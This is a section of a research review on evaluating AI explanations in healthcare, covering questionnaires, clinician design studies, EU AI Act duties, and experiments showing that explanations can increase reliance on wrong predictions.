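A comprehension test asks questions that have right answers. A researcher might ask the cardiologist whether the alert would have gone off without the weight reading. It would not, because the estimate falls to 59%, below the 67% threshold. The researcher could ask Mrs K. what the message tells her to do today and what would make her call an ambulance. People can understand an explanation without understanding the model. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which most medical experts could read the charts and pick out the main factors, but the charts did not make clear how the model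 worked.

Questionnaires measure how people feel. The System Usability Scale turns agreement with ten statements into a score from 0 to 100. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) asks people to rate how mentally and physically demanding a task was, how rushed and frustrated they felt, how hard they worked and how well they think they did. Trust questionnaires use statements such as "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind", one of the four items in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment. These answers matter in a busy clinic, where cardiologists will close a display that tires them. But a high trust score is not good or bad in itself, because it measures an attitude rather than whether people rely on the AI. A doctor can distrust an AI and still follow it, or trust it in general and overrule it about one patient. In the hotel-review experiment, people who trusted the AI more corrected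 more of their own mistakes but also gave up more of their right answers.

### When ratings point the wrong way

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known demonstration that ratings can mislead. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time advised them and explained its advice either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

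Most participants trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients (65%) and preferred that version (63%). When the AI was right, the two explanations worked about equally well. When it was wrong, participants got the answer right 63% of the time when shown similar meals and 48% of the time when shown ingredient lists. A developer who relied on the ratings would have chosen the explanation with which people caught fewer of the AI's errors.

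Buçinca and colleagues also ran a proxy task, a simplified stand-in for the real decision. Other participants saw the same kinds of explanation but had to guess what the AI would say. They guessed equally well with both kinds, so the proxy task didn't reveal the difference in catching errors. Their preferences were also reversed, with 62% choosing the AI that showed similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues think this is because someone who has to guess the AI's answer must study the explanation, while someone deciding about a meal can glance at it or skip it. Thinking aloud may also change the result. When 11 people talked through the real decisions, eight preferred the AI that showed similar meals, as most participants did in the guessing task.

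The AI was simulated, the participants were members of the public, and the topic was food, so the percentages do not carry over to cardiology. The finding that a preference can reverse when the task changes does carry over. Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they repeated both experiments.

More recent evidence suggests that ratings do predict behavior, but weakly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in following advice. Because the correlation covers all advice, whether correct or not, it does not show whether ratings predict who will stop agreeing with the AI when it is wrong.

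### What studies in healthcare have measured

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues searched five databases in May 2024 and found 82 healthcare studies in which people evaluated explanations from a real AI model. They recorded which properties each study measured and how.

| Property | Studies (of 82) | How researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 17 used only people's ratings of their own understanding; 2 used questionnaires to test how people thought the model worked |
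| Trust | about 30 | 20 used questions with fixed answers |
| Task performance | 23 | All compared decisions with the right answers |
| Confidence | 22 | Mostly ratings |
| Workload | 20 | 5 used NASA-TLX; 9 wrote their own questionnaires |
| Satisfaction | 11 | All used questions with fixed answers |
| Changed decisions or agreement with the AI | 10 | Mostly observed behaviour |
| Reliance | 2 | A rating in one study, interviews in the other |

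The last row understates how many studies measured reliance, because Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues define it much more narrowly than this report does, as willingness to hand the decision to the machine. They count changed decisions and agreement with the AI under "explanation power", the ability of an explanation to make people accept the prediction. The 23 studies that scored decisions, 28% of the total, are a better guide.

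Explanation power is a risky target. Users of interface B agreed with the AI in 93 of the 100 cases and users of interface A in 83, so B would score higher on agreement, even though its users accepted seven of the AI's ten errors.

Researchers also rarely reuse one another's questions, so measures such as trust are hard to compare across studies. CLIX-M, a 14-item checklist, is now available for evaluating explanations with clinicians, but Barki, Chouchen and colleagues (2026), in *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics*, note that its developers call it a first step that still needs testing in clinics. They also cite a review of 69 cancer studies in which 83% left clinicians out, which makes the 82 healthcare studies the more careful part of the field.

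The studies contain little evidence about interactivity. Only 18 had any interactive element, counting filters and pop-up notes, and only two of those measured whether users felt in control of the system. A two-stage experiment could also compare fixed explanations with interactive ones.

### Choices that limit a result

Mrs K.'s cardiologist looks at her data because of the alert, so they never form an opinion without the AI, as a two-stage experiment would require. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that asking for a first opinion changes the task. Earlier research suggests that people who answer first over-rely less on the AI. They may also cling to their first answer, which could be why participants in the hotel-review experiment corrected so few of their mistakes (30% without explanations and 39% with them). Two-stage experiments therefore probably underestimate how often clinicians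 would accept a wrong alert. Researchers can instead show the advice straight away, as four of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did, but then they can't calculate the relative measures and need a separate group without AI to estimate what people would have decided alone.

Participants who read invented or simplified cases cannot phone the patient to ask about her weighing scale, so they may miss errors that a clinician in practice would catch. But they also have no other patients waiting, so they may read the explanation much more carefully. These effects work in opposite directions, and the experiment cannot show which is larger. With real records, a correct alert can look like a false alarm, because doctors may have treated the patient in time to prevent the decompensation it predicted.

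In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) attribute many of the contradictions in the field to tasks without context, poor task descriptions and too little testing with the intended users. For example, studies disagree about whether experts tend to accept wrong advice.

Seven of the 22 experiments used a simulated AI, and the researchers made up its advice. This gave them full control over its errors, but also over how the explanations looked when it was wrong. These invented explanations may make errors much easier to spot than a real model's explanations would.

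Twenty of the 22 experiments used people without relevant expertise, and only three of the 82 healthcare studies examined how people with the relevant condition responded to explanations. A healthy volunteer can show whether the wording of Mrs K.'s message is clear but, unlike her, has not called the nurse twice this month over false alarms and loses nothing by choosing the wrong answer. An LLM told to play the patient is even less like Mrs K.

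Studies with clinicians are often too small to give precise results. The 82 healthcare studies averaged about 35 participants, compared with about 309 in the experiments that mostly used lay people. Of the 41 purely quantitative healthcare studies, 21 had 16 participants or fewer. Suppose 12 cardiologists each see two wrong predictions and together accept half of the 24. The true over-reliance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%, and the range is wider if each cardiologist tends to respond the same way both times. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues advise researchers who can find only a few clinicians to study them in depth with qualitative methods instead of running a tiny experiment.

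## Interviews and design studies with clinicians, developers and patients

A researcher can show eight intensive-care staff a screen, ask what they think it means and note which parts they would ignore, even though eight people are too few to measure over-reliance precisely. Developers use interviews, prototype walkthroughs and rating surveys in this way to fit an explanation to its audience before anyone uses it to make a decision.

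### One round of design for a ventilator screen

In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026) designed explanations for a system that will recommend ventilator settings in intensive care, such as how much air the machine delivers with each breath. They followed the international standard for user-centred design, in which designers describe who will use the system and where, gather those users' requirements, build a design, evaluate it with users, and then repeat these steps.

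The system will run on a tablet beside one patient's ventilator monitor, for use by resident physicians and by nurses authorized to change the ventilator settings. When first asked, future users disagreed about whether explanations mattered at all. The team then sketched 17 kinds of explanation, used a questionnaire to find out which ones people wanted, and kept five. Users wanted two of them right beside the recommendation: a warning that an input value is highly unusual, and a statement of how certain the system is. The other three could be less prominent: a list of the inputs the system had available, a chart of how much each input influenced the recommendation, and simplified if-then rules that approximate the model.

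The team then built a clickable mock-up with no working model behind it and used an LLM to generate fictional patient values. The main screen showed the recommendation, the warning, and the certainty as a percentage with a traffic light. A button opened a second screen with the three detailed explanations under tabs. The team drew two or three versions of each explanation, most of which differed in how much detail they showed.

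Four anaesthesiology residents went through the mock-up together, and four nurses did so in a separate session, partly so that the physicians would not influence them. Each group answered questions that tested whether they could read the display and chose a version of each explanation. Each person then rated how easy it was to understand, how well it suited daily work and how good it looked.

The physicians and nurses both read the displays correctly and liked the main screen, but they disagreed about how much detail the list of inputs should show. The physicians chose the fullest version, with every value and its timestamp, while the nurses chose the barest, which had only ticks and crosses. "More is less," one nurse wrote. Both groups preferred an influence chart with only the top seven inputs. The nurses mostly found the chart easy to understand but doubted that they would use it at work,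 and one physician asked what consequences to draw from it.

The reactions to the if-then rules were the most instructive, because a questionnaire about clarity alone would have missed the physicians' objections. Three of the four physicians agreed that the rules were easy to understand and attractive, and the fourth gave no answer. All four rejected them for clinical use. They feared that colleagues would think they understood the model after seeing only an approximation of it, and that inexperienced staff might learn unvalidated rules. The team did not show the rules to the nurses.

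The walkthroughs also revealed small problems that no content score could detect. To a clinician, an "outlier" is a patient with an abnormal value, so the physicians proposed renaming the outlier warning "input warning". The nurses wanted the warning to show the exact value that triggered it, and to be able to correct wrong entries by hand. With manual correction, Mrs K.'s cardiologist could have marked the new scale's readings as doubtful.

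For the next version, Jung and colleagues plan a shorter default for every explanation, with more detail a click away, and alternative designs for the main screen. They also conclude that nothing a nurse needs should appear only on the second screen, because nurses will probably not open it. They have not yet built this version, which they want to test in an experiment with patient cases.

The difference between physicians and nurses is less certain than it appears, because the physicians belonged to a research group involved in the project and had taken part in earlier steps. The nurses had never seen the system and reported little or no experience with AI decision support, so some of their dislike of detail may come from unfamiliarity rather than from their job. Neither group was treating a patient, so the participants had no practical need for an explanation. The study also provides little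 evidence about interactivity. The physicians liked being able to open a second screen, but they had no fixed display to compare it with.

### Which explanation clinicians prefer

Three studies asked clinicians to compare types of explanation for a risk prediction. Haas and colleagues interviewed cardiology staff about the heart-failure prototype described earlier. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, used records of COVID-19 patients from the hospital where their participants worked. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, surveyed staff at two American academic health systems.

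| | Haas and colleagues | Bergomi and colleagues | Brown and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 cardiologists, 2 heart-failure nurses, 1 internist | 5 infectious-disease and 5 emergency doctors | 39 hospital and critical-care nurses and physicians |
| Prediction | Decompensation in heart failure | Hospital or home care for COVID-19 | Death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours |
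| Cases per person | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Explanations compared | SHAP, counterfactuals, rules | SHAP, decision tree, Bayesian network | Feature attribution, counterfactuals, rules |
| Favourite | SHAP, ranked first by 12 of 15 | SHAP, with 72% of the infectious-disease doctors' choices and 44% of the emergency doctors' | Feature attribution, rated highest for trust and understanding |

The rules in the first and third studies came from Anchors, a method that looks for a few conditions under which the prediction is unlikely to change, even if the other inputs do. A Bayesian network is a model in the form of a diagram, which shows how variables depend on one another, with probabilities attached. People can in principle read it directly.

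Feature attribution came first in all three comparisons, and speed seems to be part of the reason. Two of the doctors in Bergomi and colleagues' study thought aloud while they worked, and each spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP chart and more than 30 seconds on a decision tree. In the heart-failure interviews, participants praised the bars and colours for giving a quick overview.

Another reason is that SHAP explanations often matched what clinicians already believed. One cardiologist expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to matter most, and was pleased to find it at the top. Ten of the 15 participants made comments like this. But such a match is a poor reason to trust an alert. Cardiologists expect weight to matter in heart failure, so the chart for Mrs K. would look just as reassuring if her scale were faulty.

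The favourite explanation types led by small margins. Brown and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had increased their trust in the prediction, on a scale from −2 to +2. The averages were 0.54 for attribution, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. When participants rated the three types again at the end of the survey, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically reliable. In the heart-failure interviews, 12 people said something positive about counterfactuals when asked about trust, compared with 11 for SHAP.

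The comparison was also not entirely fair. In Brown and colleagues' study, the counterfactual method replaced a measurement's whole history with values from another patient, and the rules contained conditions such as lactate above 1.4 at 20.4 hours after admission. Clinicians may have been responding poorly to these particular outputs and might like better-made ones. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which arises because they used one method of each type with its default settings.

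Clinicians also disagree with one another. Bergomi and colleagues had two doctors rate each case, one from each specialty, and no pair reached even moderate agreement about how understandable or useful an explanation was. The emergency doctors chose the decision tree 36% of the time, nearly as often as SHAP, and one said it resembled the mental flowcharts emergency doctors use. In the American survey, 18 of the 39 participants wanted to see several types of explanation together, and 30 wanted an attribution chart to list only the top few inputs. Haas and colleagues similarly recommend a quick overview with optional detail underneath.

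The American survey somewhat supports the idea that nurses and physicians want different things. After working through the cases, physicians considered explanations more important than they had before, while nurses' views did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest this is because nurses more often follow set protocols, which an explanation is unlikely to alter. Both groups were recruited through the same emails, so the familiarity problem is less of a concern here than in the ventilator study.

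For a developer, the misunderstandings are probably more useful than the rankings. Seven of the 15 people Haas and colleagues interviewed had trouble with what the SHAP values meant. "I don't know what a SHAP value is," one cardiologist said. Six had trouble with the counterfactuals. Some made the worrying mistake of reading the alternative scenarios, a table of changed blood values, as steps to carry out one after another. Four were unsure about the rules, for instance where the thresholds came from. These problems arose even though the interviewer had briefly introduced each explanation, and a cardiologist reading an alert at work has no interviewer to ask.

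Participants also said that trends over time and normal ranges next to the values were missing. One cardiologist said that "an 83% probability alone tells me little", but that a tenfold rise would mean calling the patient immediately. The text for Mrs K.'s cardiologist gives last week's 31% beside today's 78% for the same reason.

### Explanations that contradict each other

Two explanation methods can rank the same inputs very differently, as LIME and SHAP did on the retinopathy data. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units what they thought of such contradictions.

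The interviewers showed clinicians a prototype that warns up to eight hours before a patient is likely to deteriorate. For each of two patients, the clinicians saw the three main factors behind the alert according to each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the top factor from one method matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but none of the other method's three factors did. For the other patient, both methods included the vital sign that had set off the alarm but ranked it differently.

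The contradictions bothered the clinicians little as long as the alert was right. Most treated an alert as a reason to check on the patient, and 12 of the 14 said explanations should prompt such a review and be weighed alongside other information about the patient. A senior doctor said that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion in medicine. Six participants trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. Three were warier and said ambiguous factors could confuse people. The clinicians also thought explanations mattered most to junior staff and in complicated cases, and less as people got used to a tool.

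This tolerance is reasonable for true alerts, and every alert in the study was true. On a ward, clinicians don't yet know whether an alert is true. Suppose one method ranks Mrs K.'s weight first and another ranks her night-time heart rate first. If she is retaining fluid, either list leads to the same phone call. If the scale is faulty, a cardiologist who reads "weight" may ask about the scale, but one who reads "heart rate" probably won't. The interviews do not show how clinicians respond to contradictory reasons for a false alert, which is the case where a contradiction would be most harmful, or most useful as a warning.

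Clinicians may not look at the explanation. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study in HIV care, one clinician said they might click to see the reasons if the AI's risk rating differed from their own impression, but probably not if the two matched. This habit saves time, but it means clinicians don't see the explanation when they and the AI make the same mistake. Displays that hide detail behind a button, as the ventilator prototype does, depend on people clicking.

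Legal worries also shape what doctors want. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), an interview study, starts from the premise that extra tests and referrals give a doctor some protection against a negligence claim. A cardiologist who suspects that Mrs K.'s scale is wrong might order blood tests anyway, because the record now contains a 78% risk and three stated reasons for it. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026), based on Dutch interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts, reports that clinicians had limited legal and organisational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors when they used such systems, a problem that a better chart would not solve.

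### What patients find satisfying

Patients' preferences have been studied much less, and some of the evidence comes from people standing in for them. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a November news report, summarises a study in which physicians and patient stand-ins judged AI explanations of a diagnosis in a clinical scenario. Both groups valued explanations of what causes a condition and how it works in the body. The stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than the physicians were.

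Patients may like counterfactuals because they look like advice, but Mrs K. might respond to one about her weight by eating less when she should call the nurse. Most patients lack the knowledge to spot a bad counterfactual that the cardiologists who worried about transfusions and impossible sodium values had. A developer who offers counterfactuals because patients like them would need to limit the counterfactuals to changes a patient can safely make, and then check what patients do after reading them.

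Satisfaction among stand-ins is also a weak guide to how Mrs K. would react. The implant patients who tried the HeartLogic prototype were closer to her position, and the moving threshold troubled them. Asking how satisfied they were with the style of explanation might not have revealed this.

### Developers as readers and as authors

Developers read explanations to find faults in their models, and the evidence that explanations help them do so is mixed. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 as they used SHAP and another explanation tool to look for common problems in building models. The data scientists tended to trust the tools too much and to misuse them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Understanding models is part of a data scientist's job, so these results make it less surprising that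 cardiologists struggled with the axis labels.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately built faults into image classifiers. Some attribution methods revealed that a model had learned to rely on image backgrounds, but they were much less useful for finding mislabelled training examples. People asked to judge whether a model was defective failed to do so from the attributions and relied mainly on the model's predictions.

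In Mrs K.'s case, the attributions would be the same whether the scale was faulty or she had really gained weight. The clue to the fault is in the device log, which records that the scale is new. A developer looking for faults probably learns more from seeing attributions alongside a history of the data than from a more refined attribution method.

Developers also write explanations for other people, but what they first think to include does not match what those people ask for. Mingels and Penders found that the AI experts they interviewed focused on a system's technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use the output and act on it within their working day. Jung and colleagues had to rename "feature importance" as "parameter importance" because "feature" means little to a clinician. In the heart-failure interviews, cardiologists were shown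 an axis of SHAP values without units they recognised. Developers can catch such problems in an afternoon by showing a draft to a handful of readers, so there is little reason to skip that step.

### The legal duty to explain

Developers also have a legal reason to write explanations. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. Software that predicts decompensation and sends alerts to cardiologists would normally fall into this class.

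Bergomi and colleagues write that any AI system used in clinical practice will have to explain its reasoning to users. Jung and colleagues describe a more modest requirement, human oversight with suitable interfaces, which is closer to the text of the EU AI Act. Article 13 requires the manufacturer to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it properly. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, watching for the tendency to rely on it too much, and overriding it. Neither article requires a SHAP chart or any other particular kind of explanation. A manufacturer could plausibly comply with clear instructions, an honest account of where the system fails, and an output that clinicians can interpret.

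Patients have a separate right under Article 86. A person significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems can ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role. The right covers uses listed in the Act's third annex, including the triage of emergency patients, but medical devices become high-risk by a different route. Mrs K. would therefore normally have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of her heart-failure alert, though she might have one if an AI system had given her low priority in an emergency department.

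The Act as adopted applied its high-risk duties to the listed uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, the duties did not yet apply to medical devices at the end of 2026.

The Act does not define a "clear and meaningful" explanation, though developers have to design screens that provide one. In *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues, 2024), researchers with backgrounds in AI and in policy spent ten weeks drafting more precise rules for explanations. Each week they tried to comply with the rules or get round them, then revised the wording. They concluded that a policy has to specify what counts as evidence, and that studies with people are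 an important kind. A rule written that way would require developers to test their explanations on readers, but not to make the explanations interactive.

### Preferred explanations and wrong predictions

Nearly all the studies so far asked clinicians what they thought of an explanation. Bergomi and colleagues also asked ten doctors whether they agreed with each prediction. Each doctor saw five cases in which the AI was right and five in which it was wrong. They knew that some predictions would be wrong, but not which ones. On average they agreed with 86% of the predictions.

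The doctors agreed with the AI in 86 of 100 case reviews, and its prediction was wrong in 50 of the 100. Even if they accepted all 50 right predictions, they must also have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%. The two doctors who thought aloud each agreed nine times out of ten. One of them spent longer on the patient data when the AI's prediction was wrong, but still went along with it.

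"Wrong" here means different from what the hospital did with the patient during the pandemic, and the interviews suggest that many of these cases were borderline. The right predictions always came first, which may have taught the doctors to trust the system. More importantly, the doctors gave no answer of their own beforehand and nobody judged the cases without explanations, so the study cannot show that SHAP caused the agreement or that SHAP was worse than the decision tree in this respect. It does show that doctors can rate an explanation as clear and helpful while accepting most of the wrong predictions it accompanies.

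People can also make better decisions with an AI without feeling that they understand it better. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of telling people how well an AI performs. Stating its overall accuracy, a figure AI experts like to supply, did not help. Telling people how the AI had done on similar earlier cases improved their decisions, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. These participants did not report understanding the system any better, so a survey of perceived understanding would not have shown the benefit.

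Developers can reasonably use preferences to rule out displays that people misread or would never open, but they should be more cautious about using them to choose among the rest. Later research will also need to record more than opinions. Bergomi and colleagues recommend using the two-stage design and asking clinicians how confident they are and how difficult they find each case.

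## Experiments in which people read a fixed explanation

Randomised experiments can show whether an explanation leads people to accept wrong predictions, which the study by Bergomi and colleagues could not show. Most of the experiments below compared participants who saw only an AI's prediction with participants who also saw an explanation. All the explanations were fixed, so the results are relevant to the claim that explanations need testing on people, but they do not show whether interactive explanations would do better.

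### Four displays, two audiences

The dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, tested the same four displays on lay people and physicians. One display showed only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Each of the others added a heat map, a set of similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a paragraph written by GPT-4V, an LLM that can process images.

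In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Half showed melanomas. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two, which is close to its real accuracy. In the second experiment, which was much harder, 153 primary care physicians each saw 12 photographs of skin diseases and typed three diagnoses for each one, with the most likely first. The AI was right in roughly 79% of these cases. The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, to separate the effect of expertise from that of the task.

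Participants answered each case twice. Some answered alone and then again after seeing the AI's advice, while others answered with the advice visible and then again with it hidden.

### Lay people followed the AI when it was right and when it was wrong

Lay people working alone judged 69.7% of the photographs correctly. With the AI they reached 75.8%, still below the 83.3% the AI scored by itself. The table shows how many percentage points each display added or took away.

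| Display | All cases | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| LLM text | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. For all four displays, the loss was between 1.6 and 1.7 times the gain. If an explanation helped people tell good advice from bad, the loss would shrink as the gain grew. The explanations therefore seem to have made people follow the AI more without making them better at choosing when to follow it.

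Xu and colleagues suggest showing the public similar photographs, because comparing pictures takes more thought than accepting a story. Their results give this suggestion little support, since wrong predictions reduced performance more among people who saw similar photographs than among people who saw only the prediction.

Most of the improvement came from the AI helping people mistake fewer harmless moles for melanomas, which raised accuracy on those moles by 11.1 points. Half the photographs showed melanomas, so the overall gain of 6.1 points means accuracy on melanomas rose by only about one point.

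The quality of the LLM's text mattered less than one would hope. Three dermatologists scored every explanation from 1 to 5 for correctness and for informativeness, and an explanation counted as low-quality if it averaged below 3 on either. When the AI was right but the explanation was low-quality, people with LLM text were right 11.7 points more often than people with heat maps and 9.2 points more often than people with similar photographs. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

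The LLM text rarely invented symptoms and more often cited real criteria for melanoma, such as an irregular border, that the mole met only in part. When the AI was wrong, the text also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions to the LLM may have made it sound more confident than it needed to. A more cautious text might therefore mislead fewer people.

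### How accurate the AI has to be

A developer choosing between LLM text and a bare prediction needs to know which will work better at the accuracy the AI has in practice. Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right. If the effects in the table stay the same whatever p is, lay people's accuracy changes by this many points:

LLM text: 13.4p − 21.1(1 − p)

prediction only: 8.6p − 14.6(1 − p)

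At the experiment's p of 0.833, the formulas give 7.7 and 4.7, close to the measured 7.7 and 4.8. The two formulas give equal values when 4.8p = 6.5(1 − p), or p ≈ 0.58.

| AI right in | Change with LLM text | Change with prediction only |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of cases | +11.7 | +7.4 |
| 83% | +7.7 | +4.7 |
| 70% | +3.1 | +1.6 |
| 60% | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| 50% | −3.9 | −3.0 |

At the break-even point, both displays already lower accuracy. LLM text lowers it when p is below about 0.61, and the bare prediction does so below about 0.63. On these figures, LLM text gives lay people higher average accuracy than the bare prediction at every value of p where showing them the AI improves their accuracy.

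That conclusion depends on counting all mistakes equally. At p = 0.833, LLM text gains 4.0 points over the bare prediction in the cases the AI gets right and loses 1.1 in the cases it gets wrong. If mistakes in the second group are nearly four times as harmful as those in the first, the advantage disappears. Wrongly reassuring someone about a melanoma could easily be that much worse than needlessly telling them to see a doctor.

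The value of p also has to describe the cases in which people read the explanation. Suppose 5% of heart-failure patients decompensate in a given fortnight, and a model catches 80% of them while raising a false alarm for 10% of the others. The model is right for about 90% of patients overall, but only about 30% of its alerts are right. Mrs K. reads a message only when there is an alert, so the relevant p is 0.30. The mole figures would not carry over exactly to heart failure, but 0.90 would still be the wrong value to put into the formula.

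The assumption of constant effects is also doubtful, because people who notice an AI making many mistakes may stop following it, and a less accurate model may make cruder errors that are easier to spot. The estimates are rough too, because each person saw only two wrong predictions. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, Xu and colleagues estimated the extra loss from LLM text at 4.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3. If the gain stays fixed, that interval corresponds to a break-even point anywhere from p ≈ 0.06 to p ≈ 0.66. The overall difference in accuracy between the four displays was not statistically reliable.

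### Physicians lost little, but they had little to lose

Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The prediction alone helped them most (25.8 points) and LLM text helped them least (17.7 points), the opposite of the order for lay people. This 8.1-point gap could well be chance, since its confidence interval runs from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4.4 in favour of the text. LLM text therefore gave physicians no detectable gain in accuracy over the prediction alone.

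Wrong predictions changed the physicians' accuracy by about two points at most, whichever display they saw. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), Xu attributes this to experts checking an explanation against what they already know, whereas for a less experienced reader "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

This is plausible, but part of the difference is probably arithmetic. Bad advice can lower accuracy by at most 11.5 points for physicians who are right 11.5% of the time, but by much more for lay people who are right 70% of the time. The physicians also made limited use of good advice. Even with an AI that was right in about four cases out of five, their first diagnosis was right in only a third of cases. The right diagnosis was in their top three about 60% of the time, which suggests that many of them listed the AI's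 answer below their own.

The medical students' results deserve more weight because they did the same task. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they got no case right when the AI was wrong, and they found more such people among the students. But a weak diagnostician could get all of these cases wrong without being influenced by the AI. Someone with an 11.5% chance of getting each of two cases right will miss both 78% of the time. The label therefore partly reflects skill, and so does the finding that deferential participants did worse when working alone. Expertise probably protects people from deferring to the AI when it is wrong, but these experiments cannot show by how much.

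LLM text did help physicians in one respect. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with LLM text, compared with 0.08 without AI. The correlation held up even when the AI was wrong, whereas the other explanations weakened it in those cases. Xu and colleagues suspect that physicians distrust LLM text and so think harder when they read it. The correlation shows that more confident physicians were more often right, but not whether their level of confidence matched how often they were right.

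An older experiment suggests that clinicians can be misled when their unaided accuracy is higher. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own. A standard AI raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with heat maps of the chest X-ray.

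Jabbour and colleagues also built biased models. One, for example, always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. Biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when heat maps were added, even though the maps highlighted parts of the image that had no bearing on the diagnosis, which should have exposed the fault. The difference of about two points could have been due to chance. The explanations did not reliably protect these clinicians from the biased predictions, even though they were experienced and the task was part of their ordinary work.

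### Seeing the AI first

In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, people who saw the AI's advice before answering did better on their first answer, as expected when the AI is more accurate than they are. After both rounds, seeing the advice first made no detectable difference to accuracy among lay people or physicians.

Showing the AI first may have changed who deferred. The share of lay people who were deferential was 8.4 points higher on average when the AI came first, but this difference was not statistically reliable after the researchers adjusted for other factors. The largest rise among physicians was 19 points, for those who read LLM text. This amounts to only three or four people, because the 153 physicians were spread over eight combinations of display and order, with about 19 in each.

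Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This is sensible where wrong advice is the main danger, but it may also lead clinicians to reject correct advice. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations in which over 300 medical professionals decided first and then saw AI advice on knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart traces and other material. Average accuracy rose by only two points. Appropriate reliance stayed well below 50%, and rejecting correct advice was more common and more damaging than accepting wrong advice, perhaps because the doctors were reluctant to change their first answers.

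The best order therefore depends on the AI's accuracy, how harmful a delay would be, and whether the doctor would have formed an opinion before seeing the alert. Mrs K.'s cardiologist usually would not have formed one.

### Radiologists who read the AI's reasoning

The most encouraging result for explanations written by an LLM comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each read 20 cases, with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image per case, and typed a diagnosis in their own words. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis reached by step-by-step reasoning.

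Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the short answer. Compared with no AI, scores were 5.0 points higher with the short answer and 2.5 points higher with the list of five, but neither difference was statistically reliable.

Some of the advantage came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned and 15 when it gave the short answer. When it gave a list, its top diagnosis was right in 13. Radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time, so one more correct diagnosis in 20 could raise their accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points, if they would otherwise have got that case wrong. That is more than half of the 7.2-point advantage over the short answer.

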